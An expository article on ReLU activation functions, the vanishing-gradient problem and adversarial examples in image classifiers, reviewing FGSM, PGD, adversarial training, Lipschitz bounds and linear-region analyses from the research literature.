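# Unbounded ReLU activations, adversarial inputs and the vanishing-gradient trade-off

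## Why networks use ReLU, and what an adversarial input is

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that many artificial neural networks apply inside every layer. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers as they are, however large. ReLU spread between about 2010 and 2013 because deep networks built from it proved easier to train than networks built from earlier S-shaped functions. At about the same time, researchers found that trained networks make mistakes, often with high confidence, on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount. Some of them blamed ReLU's design, arguing that its steady slope and lack of an upper limit let a small change in the input grow as it passes through the network.

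That argument involves a function's range, which is the set of values it can output, and its slope, which is how fast the output changes when the input does. ReLU's range has no upper limit and its slope never exceeds 1. It is easy to mistake the effects of one property for those of the other.

### Neurons, slopes and saturation

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias:

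z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

This sum z is the pre-activation. The neuron applies its activation function f to z and passes the result f(z), its activation, to other neurons. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and a deep network is a stack of layers, each fed by the one below. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

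If f were linear, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a chain of linear functions is itself linear. So f must be nonlinear. Four choices of f matter here.

| Function | Formula | Range | Slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.25, at z = 0 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | between −1 and 1 | 1 − tanh²(z) | 1, at z = 0 |
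| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 below zero, 1 above | 1 |
| Capped ReLU | min(t, max(0, z)) | 0 to t | 1 between 0 and t, 0 elsewhere | 1 |

The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are one half, which gives the limit of 0.25. The slope falls quickly as z moves away from zero. At z = 5 the sigmoid outputs 0.993 and its slope is about 0.007, so even a sizeable change in the pre-activation barely changes the output. A neuron in this state is called saturated. ReLU saturates only below zero, and above zero its slope is 1 however large z is.

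Tanh, ReLU and capped ReLU all have a maximum slope of 1, so a bounded function can be as steep as an unbounded one. Having no upper bound lets ReLU keep that slope for every positive input.

### The vanishing gradient

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For each weight, the training algorithm uses the weight gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The standard way to compute it is backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back towards the input, multiplying slopes.

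A network with one neuron per layer and no biases shows the mechanism. Here z₁ = w₁x, then z₂ = w₂f(z₁), and so on up to the last layer, n. A small change in z₁ changes z₂ by f′(z₁)w₂ times as much, where f′ is the slope of f. Chaining these steps gives

∂Loss/∂z₁ = f′(z₁)w₂ × f′(z₂)w₃ × … × f′(zₙ₋₁)wₙ × ∂Loss/∂zₙ

Multiplying this by x gives the gradient for the first weight, and multiplying it by w₁ instead gives the input gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Training uses the weight gradient and many attacks use the input gradient, and both gradients contain the same long product.

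Suppose the path back crosses ten sigmoid neurons and every weight is 1. Each factor is at most 0.25, so the product is at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth. Almost no training signal reaches the first layer, so it learns almost nothing, a problem called the vanishing gradient. Along a path of ten active ReLU neurons with the same weights, the product is exactly 1. Tanh falls in between. Its slope is 1 only at zero, and if all ten pre-activations equal 1, the product is about 0.0002. A university course chapter, *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient*, includes a run with ten hidden sigmoid layers and random weights in which the signal fell from 0.14 at the output to 0.00000008 at the first layer, a ratio of roughly half a millionth.

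Hochreiter showed in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* why larger weights don't prevent vanishing gradients. A weight above 4 could cancel a slope of 0.25, but a larger weight also enlarges the pre-activation. This pushes the sigmoid into its flat region, where the slope shrinks faster than the weight grows. For a neuron with a single input of 1 and no bias, the factor (slope times weight) peaks at about 0.22 when the weight is near 1.5 and is below 0.003 when the weight is 8.

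ReLU does not fully remove the vanishing-gradient problem. An inactive neuron has slope 0, so no gradient passes through it. If a neuron's pre-activation is negative on every training example, it gets no gradient and its weights stop updating. This is known as a dead ReLU. *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* puts the share of dead neurons in practice at 10 to 40 per cent, especially with large training steps or poor starting weights. The chapter's own ten-layer ReLU run unintentionally shows the effect of an inactive neuron. The run appears under a heading about gradients flowing, but the printed gradient is exactly 0 at both ends of the network because the output neuron was also a ReLU and was inactive.

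Badly scaled weights make gradients vanish or explode even when every slope is 1. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, analyzed this case for layers of equal width. Each step back through a layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by the layer width times the variance of the weights. A common method of choosing random starting weights made that factor one third, so over ten layers the variance falls by a factor of 59,049 and the typical size of the gradient by a factor of 243. If the factor is above 1, the gradient explodes.

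### How ReLU came into use

Hochreiter had begun this analysis in a 1991 diploma thesis on recurrent networks. These networks apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, so processing a long sequence is like running a very deep network. In one experiment in the later paper, a network had to remember a symbol across ten steps, and a standard gradient method failed in every trial, even after five million training sequences.

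Ordinary layered networks had the same problem. Glorot and Bengio trained sigmoid networks with up to five hidden layers of a thousand neurons each and tracked the activations during training. With four hidden layers, the outputs of the top one soon dropped to nearly 0 and began to recover only after a long plateau. With five, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the lower layers are still random early in training and provide nothing useful, so training pushes the top layer's outputs toward 0. A sigmoid saturates there, which deprives the lower layers of the signal they need to become useful. Tanh avoids this because its curve is steepest at an output of 0.

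That same year, Nair and Hinton (2010) reached ReLU by a different route in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Their networks used neurons that switch on or off at random, and they wanted a neuron that could express more than one bit. They imagined infinitely many copies of an on-off neuron, each a little harder to switch on than the last. The copies' total activity closely follows log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that ReLU, max(0, z), approximates. On NORB, a set of images of toys against cluttered backgrounds, a network with two hidden layers of the new units had an error rate of 17.6 per cent, against 23.6 per cent with on-off units, both without preliminary training. Nair and Hinton credit Jarrett and colleagues with trying the function earlier, in 2009.

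Nair and Hinton valued ReLUs partly because their output has no upper limit, not because they reduce vanishing gradients. If every pixel in an image becomes twice as bright, and the neurons have no biases, then every active ReLU doubles its output and every inactive one stays at zero. This preserves the neurons' relative outputs through any number of layers. A cap would change them as soon as some neurons reached it.

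In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) linked ReLU to gradient flow. They noted that about half of the neurons in a newly initialised ReLU network output exactly zero, and that the network is linear on the rest, so gradients flow well along the active paths. They compared ReLU with tanh on four image datasets, without pre-training, and ReLU had the lower error on all four. The gap was narrowest on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits (1.43 against 1.57 per cent), and widest on a much larger set of distorted characters (32.64 against 36.46 per cent). To test whether the flat part below zero was blocking the training signal, they replaced ReLU with the smooth curve log(1 + eᶻ), which is never quite flat. It did worse than ReLU on all four datasets. Outputting exactly zero seems to do little harm as long as some neurons in each layer stay active.

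Glorot and colleagues worried that ReLU's unlimited range could lead to very large activations and cause numerical problems. They added a penalty on activation size to address this, but did not consider attackers.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) made ReLU standard with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network of 60 million weights and biases on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, using what they called non-saturating neurons to speed up training. The correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses on 18.9 per cent of test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system. In speech recognition, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013) found in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* that replacing sigmoid units with ReLU made training faster and simpler and improved accuracy on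 new data. Some later networks, including the BERT and GPT language models, use GELU, a smoothed variant of ReLU that also has no upper limit.

### Adversarial inputs and the attacks that find them

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy credit the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks to an earlier paper by Szegedy and others. That paper reported that for some image collections the altered picture looks identical to the original, and that several networks with different designs often misclassify the same altered picture.

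Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which would not reveal a flaw in the network. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and it is measured in a chosen norm. The max norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order, so a budget means little unless the norm is given. On an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 has a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white has a norm of 1 in both.

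The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker computes the input gradient by backpropagation and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss)

One backward pass through the network is enough to compute an adversarial input. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers. Its neurons were maxout units, relatives of ReLU that output the largest of several weighted sums. People can still read the altered digits easily, because the originals are nearly pure black and white. In their example for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the answer.

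Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step with many smaller ones. After each step the attacker brings the image back inside the budget, which for the max norm means clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

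The conjecture assumes usable gradients. If saturation makes the input gradient exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD changes the image. An adversarial example may still exist within the perturbation budget, in which case the network only appears robust, a problem called gradient masking.

In the Carlini–Wagner attack, there is usually no fixed budget, and the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the error. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states this formally as minimising the distance between x and x + δ, provided that the classifier assigns x + δ to the attacker's chosen class and all pixel values stay valid. Carlini and Wagner published versions for three distances (the third counts how many pixels change) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where they used them to break a well-known defence,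 defensive distillation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the attack as the best method then available for finding small Euclidean changes, but slow because it needs a great many iterations. Since the attacker can keep enlarging the change until it works, the size of the change is usually the informative result.

The usual measure for attacks with a budget is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

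Adversarial training is the most direct defence: make adversarial examples against the current state of the network, train on them, and repeat as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and FGSM-altered images equal weight in training and cut the error under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. That figure says little about stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

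minimise over weights: the average of [ maximise over allowed δ: Loss(x + δ) ]

The inner problem is to find the attack, and the outer problem is to train the network to withstand it. Their networks reached a robust accuracy of 89 per cent on MNIST and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried that had full access to the network.

### One product, two uses

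The suspicion that trainability and resistance to disturbance conflict predates any of these attacks. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) studied recurrent networks that must hold information for a long time despite continuing noise. They concluded that such a network is either resistant to noise or "efficiently trainable by gradient descent, but not both". El Hihi and Bengio restate the reason in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*. To store information reliably, the network has to stay in states where each step shrinks small differences, so that disturbances die out. But the training signal is a product of those same shrinking factors, so it dies out too.

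That result concerns memory and random noise, whereas an image classifier doesn't have to hold a bit through a long sequence, and an attacker chooses the disturbance. But both cases involve the same kind of product of slopes and weights. ReLU keeps that product from fading along its active paths, which is why deep networks train well with it. The input gradient that an attacker follows runs along those paths too, which raises the question of whether the property that helps training also helps the attacker.

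## The argument that near-linear units let small input changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, whereas an early guess had blamed extreme nonlinearity. A neuron adds up many inputs, so changes too small to notice in any one input can produce a large change in the sum. ReLU and similar units are close to linear, so they pass much of that change on to the next layer.

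### Small changes to a weighted sum

Take a neuron with n inputs and let an attacker change each input by at most ε. To raise the neuron's pre-activation as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. This is the perturbation ε·sign(w). Each input then adds ε|wᵢ| to the pre-activation, and the total shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

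where m is the mean absolute weight. The budget limits the change in each input but not the number of inputs, so the shift can be large even when ε is tiny.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With ε = 0.25 and m = 0.05, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the attacker changed each pixel by the same amount but chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift would be 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, 28 times smaller.

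This also explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits in which they had randomly raised or lowered each pixel by ε. The network still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without the noise.

The argument applies even to models without a hidden layer, such as logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum through a sigmoid. For this model, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent on digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

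Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the formula's apparent implication that larger images make a classifier more vulnerable. The original sum w·x also has n terms, they argued, and if it also grows in proportion to n, the attacker gains nothing. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, trained a linear classifier at each size, and chose perturbations just large enough to make it misread 99 per cent of the digits. The Euclidean norm of the perturbation rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes.

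They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the class boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) makes a different correction, for the size of the weights. Standard initialization scales starting weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, to keep signals at a constant size, so the shift εmn grows as √n. Moving from an MNIST digit to an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input values multiplies the shift by about 14, rather than the 192 that growth in proportion to n would give.

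With random weights, w·x doesn't grow with image size, because its positive and negative terms largely cancel, so larger images do help the attacker. Tanay and Griffin's ratio stays constant only if the weights match the image well enough for most terms of w·x to have the same sign.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a match. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute input slopes grew as √n, and so did vulnerability. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, at high strength, removed it. According to *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can do the same with little loss of accuracy, although in a network with two hidden ReLU layers robustness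 kept falling as images grew. More inputs can therefore make a network more vulnerable, but how much more depends on the weights it learns.

### From one neuron to many layers

A shift in one neuron matters only if later layers carry it to the output. The Lipschitz constant limits how much they can amplify it, since it is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function allows. For a matrix of weights W, measured in the Euclidean norm, it equals the spectral norm ‖W‖, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For an activation function it is the largest slope. When one function feeds another, the constants multiply to give an upper bound. For a network with L matrices of weights,

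output change ≤ ‖W₁‖ × s₁ × ‖W₂‖ × s₂ × … × ‖W_L‖ × input change

where sₖ is the largest slope of the activation function in layer k. In the usual version, which appears in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), every sₖ is at most 1 and drops out. If ten weight matrices each have norm 2, the bound allows a change to grow by a factor of 1,024.

For the same weights, ReLU, tanh and capped ReLU therefore have the same bound. ReLU's lack of an upper limit does not affect it. Ten layers of sigmoids lower the bound by a factor of about a million, just as they shrink the training signal.

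The bound can be far above the true constant because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two signals and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each matrix has norm 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but the pair returns positive signals unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

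The bound also ignores the fact that some ReLUs are off. If two neurons receive x and −x, and the output is the difference between their activations, then

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

The output changes exactly as fast as the input, but both weight matrices have norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. The output could change that fast only if both neurons were active at once, which is impossible. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the product bound holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1. Methods that use this fact give tighter bounds, but the tightest of them are too slow for very large networks. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

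Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap. They used the steepest response to the input they found on training examples as a lower bound on the true constant. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product exceeded this lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude.

In a problem with only two inputs, a dense search of a million points was used to check which bound was closer to the truth. The steepest response it found was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 from the training points and an upper bound of 389 from the product. The function changed fastest near the boundary between classes, where some of the training points lay. In another experiment, training a ReLU network with 256 neurons per hidden layer increased the lower bound 63-fold. The activation function did not change during training, so the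 increase came from the weights.

The product is still useful when training keeps it small. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train networks this way, so that the bound can be used to prove that no perturbation up to a given Euclidean norm changes the network's answer. For an ordinary network, a bound of 10⁴⁰ gives almost no information about how easily an attacker can succeed.

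### The slopes that training and attacks share

In a chain of single neurons, the weight gradient and the input gradient contain the same product of slopes. Full layers work the same way. Let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of layer k's neurons at the current input, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the logits. Backpropagation computes

e = D₁W₂ᵀD₂W₃ᵀ … D_{L−1}W_Lᵀg

The gradient for the first layer's weights is exᵀ, and the input gradient is W₁ᵀe. If saturation makes every slope in one hidden layer ten times smaller, both gradients become ten times smaller.

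The choice of initial weights creates a similar conflict. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that weights large enough to preserve a signal through many layers are too large to give small input gradients. Smaller weights would reduce the input gradients, but the signal would fade and a deep network could not train.

The conflict is not strict, however, because the gradient for a layer's weights depends on the slopes in that layer and the layers above it, whereas the input gradient passes through every layer. Saturating only the first layer would therefore weaken the input gradient while leaving the later layers able to learn.

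The two needs also arise at different times. Training needs usable gradients along the way, and robustness needs the finished network to be stable around its data. A network of ReLUs can learn while its units are active and still end up with flat stretches, because two ReLUs can form a cap:

max(0, z) − max(0, z − t) = min(t, max(0, z))

Goodfellow and colleagues argued more generally that a linear model can't be constant around each training example while giving different examples different outputs, but a network with enough hidden neurons can. Adversarial training adds an incentive to learn such a function that ordinary training lacks, and it made their maxout network much more resistant to FGSM without changing its units.

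A small input gradient doesn't guarantee robustness either. For example, σ(100z), a sigmoid made a hundred times steeper, has a slope of 25 at z = 0 but is flat nearly everywhere else. Its slope is only about 0.0000002 at both z = −0.2 and z = 0.2, yet moving z from the first point to the second changes the output from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1. A gradient attack that starts on the flat part may miss this change, a problem known as gradient masking.

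A gentle slope can be safer than a flat one. If one class lies at z = −1, the other at z = 1, and the score is simply z, the slope is 1 everywhere and training always has a signal. An attacker still has to move an input by a full unit to reach the boundary at 0. The distance to the boundary of a linear score f is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, so robustness depends on the slope relative to the margin between the correct class and its rival. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both the slopes and the margins ten times larger and leaves the set of adversarial examples unchanged.

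### A unit's range and its slope

The εmn argument requires units whose output keeps changing as their input changes, but that output can be bounded. Goodfellow and colleagues also applied the argument to sigmoid networks, because designers tune these to stay mostly in the steep middle of the sigmoid curve.

A capped ReLU has slope 1 everywhere between zero and its cap. Suppose a neuron with 784 inputs, a mean absolute weight of m = 0.05 and a cap of 6 starts at a pre-activation of 2. An attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the pre-activation by 3.92, to 5.92. This is still below the cap, so the neuron's output and input gradient are the same as an ordinary ReLU's. The cap therefore has no effect on the attack or on how the attacker finds it.

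With ε = 0.25, the pre-activation reaches 11.8, but the cap holds the output at 6. The output therefore rises by 4, where an ordinary ReLU's would rise by 9.8. No perturbation can change the output of a neuron capped at t by more than t, and a published stability bound for capped ReLU uses this limit. Small perturbations have no effect on the output of a neuron whose pre-activation is already well above the cap, but the slope there is 0, so the neuron also passes back no training signal.

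Training can also undo a cap by rescaling the weights. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias become ten times smaller and its outgoing weights ten times larger, then

10 × min(t, max(0, z/10)) = min(10t, max(0, z))

and the cap is in effect ten times higher. A cap on the units limits the network's response only if something also limits the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues mention the lack of an upper limit once in the 2014 paper, separately from the argument about linearity. They tried adversarial training that disturbed the hidden activations instead of the input. Networks with unbounded units learned to make their activations very large, which made a disturbance of fixed size relatively small without making the network more robust to changes in the input. With saturating units, disturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as disturbing the input.

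### The evidence in the 2014 paper

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against models of several kinds. Confidence in the table is the average confidence in the wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
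| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The two linear classifiers failed almost completely, which supports the claim that linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable. The experiment also tested whether learning the distribution of the images helps, using a deep Boltzmann machine. This model had an error rate of 97.5 per cent, so learning the distribution did not protect it. Its units have sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1, so the result also shows that bounded units are not enough to protect a model.

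Two further results suggest that maxout networks behave much like linear models. As the attack strength ε increased for one digit, the maxout network's logits changed along visibly straight segments, and its wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of ε. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an adversarial digit made for the maxout network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for an RBF network and the maxout network.

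A radial basis function (RBF) unit has its highest output when the input matches a stored centre, and its output falls towards zero as the input moves away in any direction. The shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled, though this is weak immunity given how often the network was wrong.

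The confidence figures are also hard to compare across models. In a softmax over ten classes, the top probability is always at least 10 per cent, so a figure of 1.2 per cent must come from scores that don't add up to 1. The RBF result also doesn't separate the effect of range from the effect of slope, because an RBF unit is bounded and also flat far from its centre.

RBF units respond only near their centres, so they generalise poorly when an image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to overcome this with deep RBF networks and other models built from quadratic units. Every version that suppressed its response strongly enough to resist attack had high error even on its training data. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

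The error rates show that several easily trained models are easy to perturb. The evidence that robust models are hard to train is much weaker, because it rests on attempts that used the optimisation methods of 2014 and for which Goodfellow and colleagues give no figures. They suggested that better optimisers might remove the trade-off.

### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so it divides the input space into regions with one linear function in each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, used this fact to test the linear explanation. They developed a way to find every point where a straight line between two images crosses into another region. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region.

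Sotoudeh and Thakur found many regions between the two. For ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, the line towards the FGSM image crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. On CIFAR-10, the median ratio was 1.78. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions and that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

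The region counts refute exact linearity, but they don't show how much the slope changes between regions. Any large network has many regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the average number along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the length of the line. A function with hundreds of regions along a line can still be nearly linear there if the slope changes only slightly from one to the next.

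Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that something like this happens in networks with random weights and a fixed number of sufficiently wide layers. The input gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around a given input, even though ReLUs can switch on and off inside it. A step along the gradient then reverses the sign of the output, and the step's size relative to the input shrinks roughly as 1/√n. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) contains a similar proof for smooth activation functions as well as ReLU. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay this close to linear.

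A high number of crossings may also be a sign of sensitivity. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, derived a formula in which the density of regions near the data depends on how steeply each neuron's pre-activation responds to the input. When the response is steeper, a step of a given length carries more neurons across their switching points. FGSM picks a direction to which the network responds strongly, so more crossings there are roughly what one would expect from the linear explanation.

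Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipated part of this reply. They noted that the explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, and compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line. The average difference was more than 250 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the counts because it rules out a nearly constant gradient in these trained networks. It is still not decisive, because the loss at the end of the line depends only on the slope along the line, and the gradient can change greatly in other directions without affecting that slope.

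If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and PGD, a stronger attack, could do no better. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites PGD's greater success as a sign that local nonlinearity is important.

For very small budgets, though, the slope at the original input predicts vulnerability well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many ReLU networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with different defences at different strengths, and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range. The average size of the input gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, whichever defence it had.

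An inequality in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) accommodates both findings:

|Loss(x + δ) − Loss(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ₓLoss(x)| + γ

The first term on the right is the change in loss that the input gradient predicts, and γ is the largest departure from that prediction within the budget. An attacker can exploit the loss's steepness through the first term and its bending through γ. If both terms are small, the loss can't change much.

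Adversarial training also reduces the bending. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line around ImageNet images was about a hundred times smaller for two robustly trained networks than for an ordinary one. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw a similar but less consistent pattern. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method that optimises a provable guarantee of robustness, had about a third as many regions along the FGSM lines as ordinary networks. PGD training reduced the number on CIFAR-10 but slightly increased it on MNIST.

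Networks can therefore become more robust while becoming more linear around their data, so "too linear" is the wrong description of what makes a network vulnerable. The εmn calculation still holds, because it gives the distance a perturbation can move a sum with given weights. A nearly linear function is robust if its weights give it a gentle slope relative to its margin, but if the slope is steep, many small changes add up to a wrong answer.

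Researchers still disagree about why training produces such steep responses. Tanay and Griffin attribute them to class boundaries that tilt until they lie close to the data, which happens when a model fits directions in which the data hardly vary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is no consensus on the mechanism. They propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing this overlap changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changed the overlap.

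## Theorems about distant inputs and about networks with other activations

Because ReLU has no upper limit, a ReLU classifier provably becomes almost certain of its answer far enough from the training data, whatever the input is. However, adversarial examples lie close to the data, and the theorems about small perturbations also cover bounded units.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the result by multiplying an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin along a ray.

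Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are an affine function of the input, Vx + a, for some matrix V and vector a. Each region is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually remain in one of them.

In that last region the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The gap between the class with the largest vₖ·x and any other class grows linearly with α. Softmax exponentiates these gaps, so confidence in the leading class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that V never has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

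A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the effect. Let the logits of classes A and B be

A = max(0, x) and B = 2 · max(0, x − 2)

The last two columns of the table give the network's confidence in B, first with ordinary ReLUs and then with both neurons capped at 6.

| x | A | B | Confidence in B, ReLU | Confidence in B, capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 88% | 88% |
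| 8 | 8 | 12 | 98.2% | 99.75% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| 14 | 14 | 24 | 99.995% | 99.75% |

If the training data lay between 0 and 5, nothing in the data would justify the network's nearly 100 per cent confidence at 14. For negative x, both neurons are off and confidence stays at 50 per cent however far x is from zero. Both rows of V are zero there, which is the case the theorem excludes.

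The capped network is also piecewise affine, but both of its neurons are constant far from the origin, so V is again zero and confidence levels off at 99.75 per cent. That level is no more justified than 99.995 per cent. At x = 8 the cap even raises confidence, because the neuron for A reaches the cap first.

If the last hidden layer's outputs lie between 0 and t, the gap between two logits is at most t times the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights, plus any difference in bias. With 100 neurons, a cap of 6 and an average absolute weight difference of 0.05, the gap can reach 30. A two-class softmax then gives a confidence within about 10⁻¹³ of 1. Bounded units therefore prevent confidence from tending to 1, but the network can still assign a wrong class a confidence very close to 1.

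By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K when the input is far from all the stored centres. Each unit's output falls back to zero there, so the logits become equal. A tanh or capped unit instead stays at whatever extreme it has reached, and its weight can differ between classes, so the logits can remain unequal. Tent activations, which rise and then return to zero, use the same idea as RBF units.

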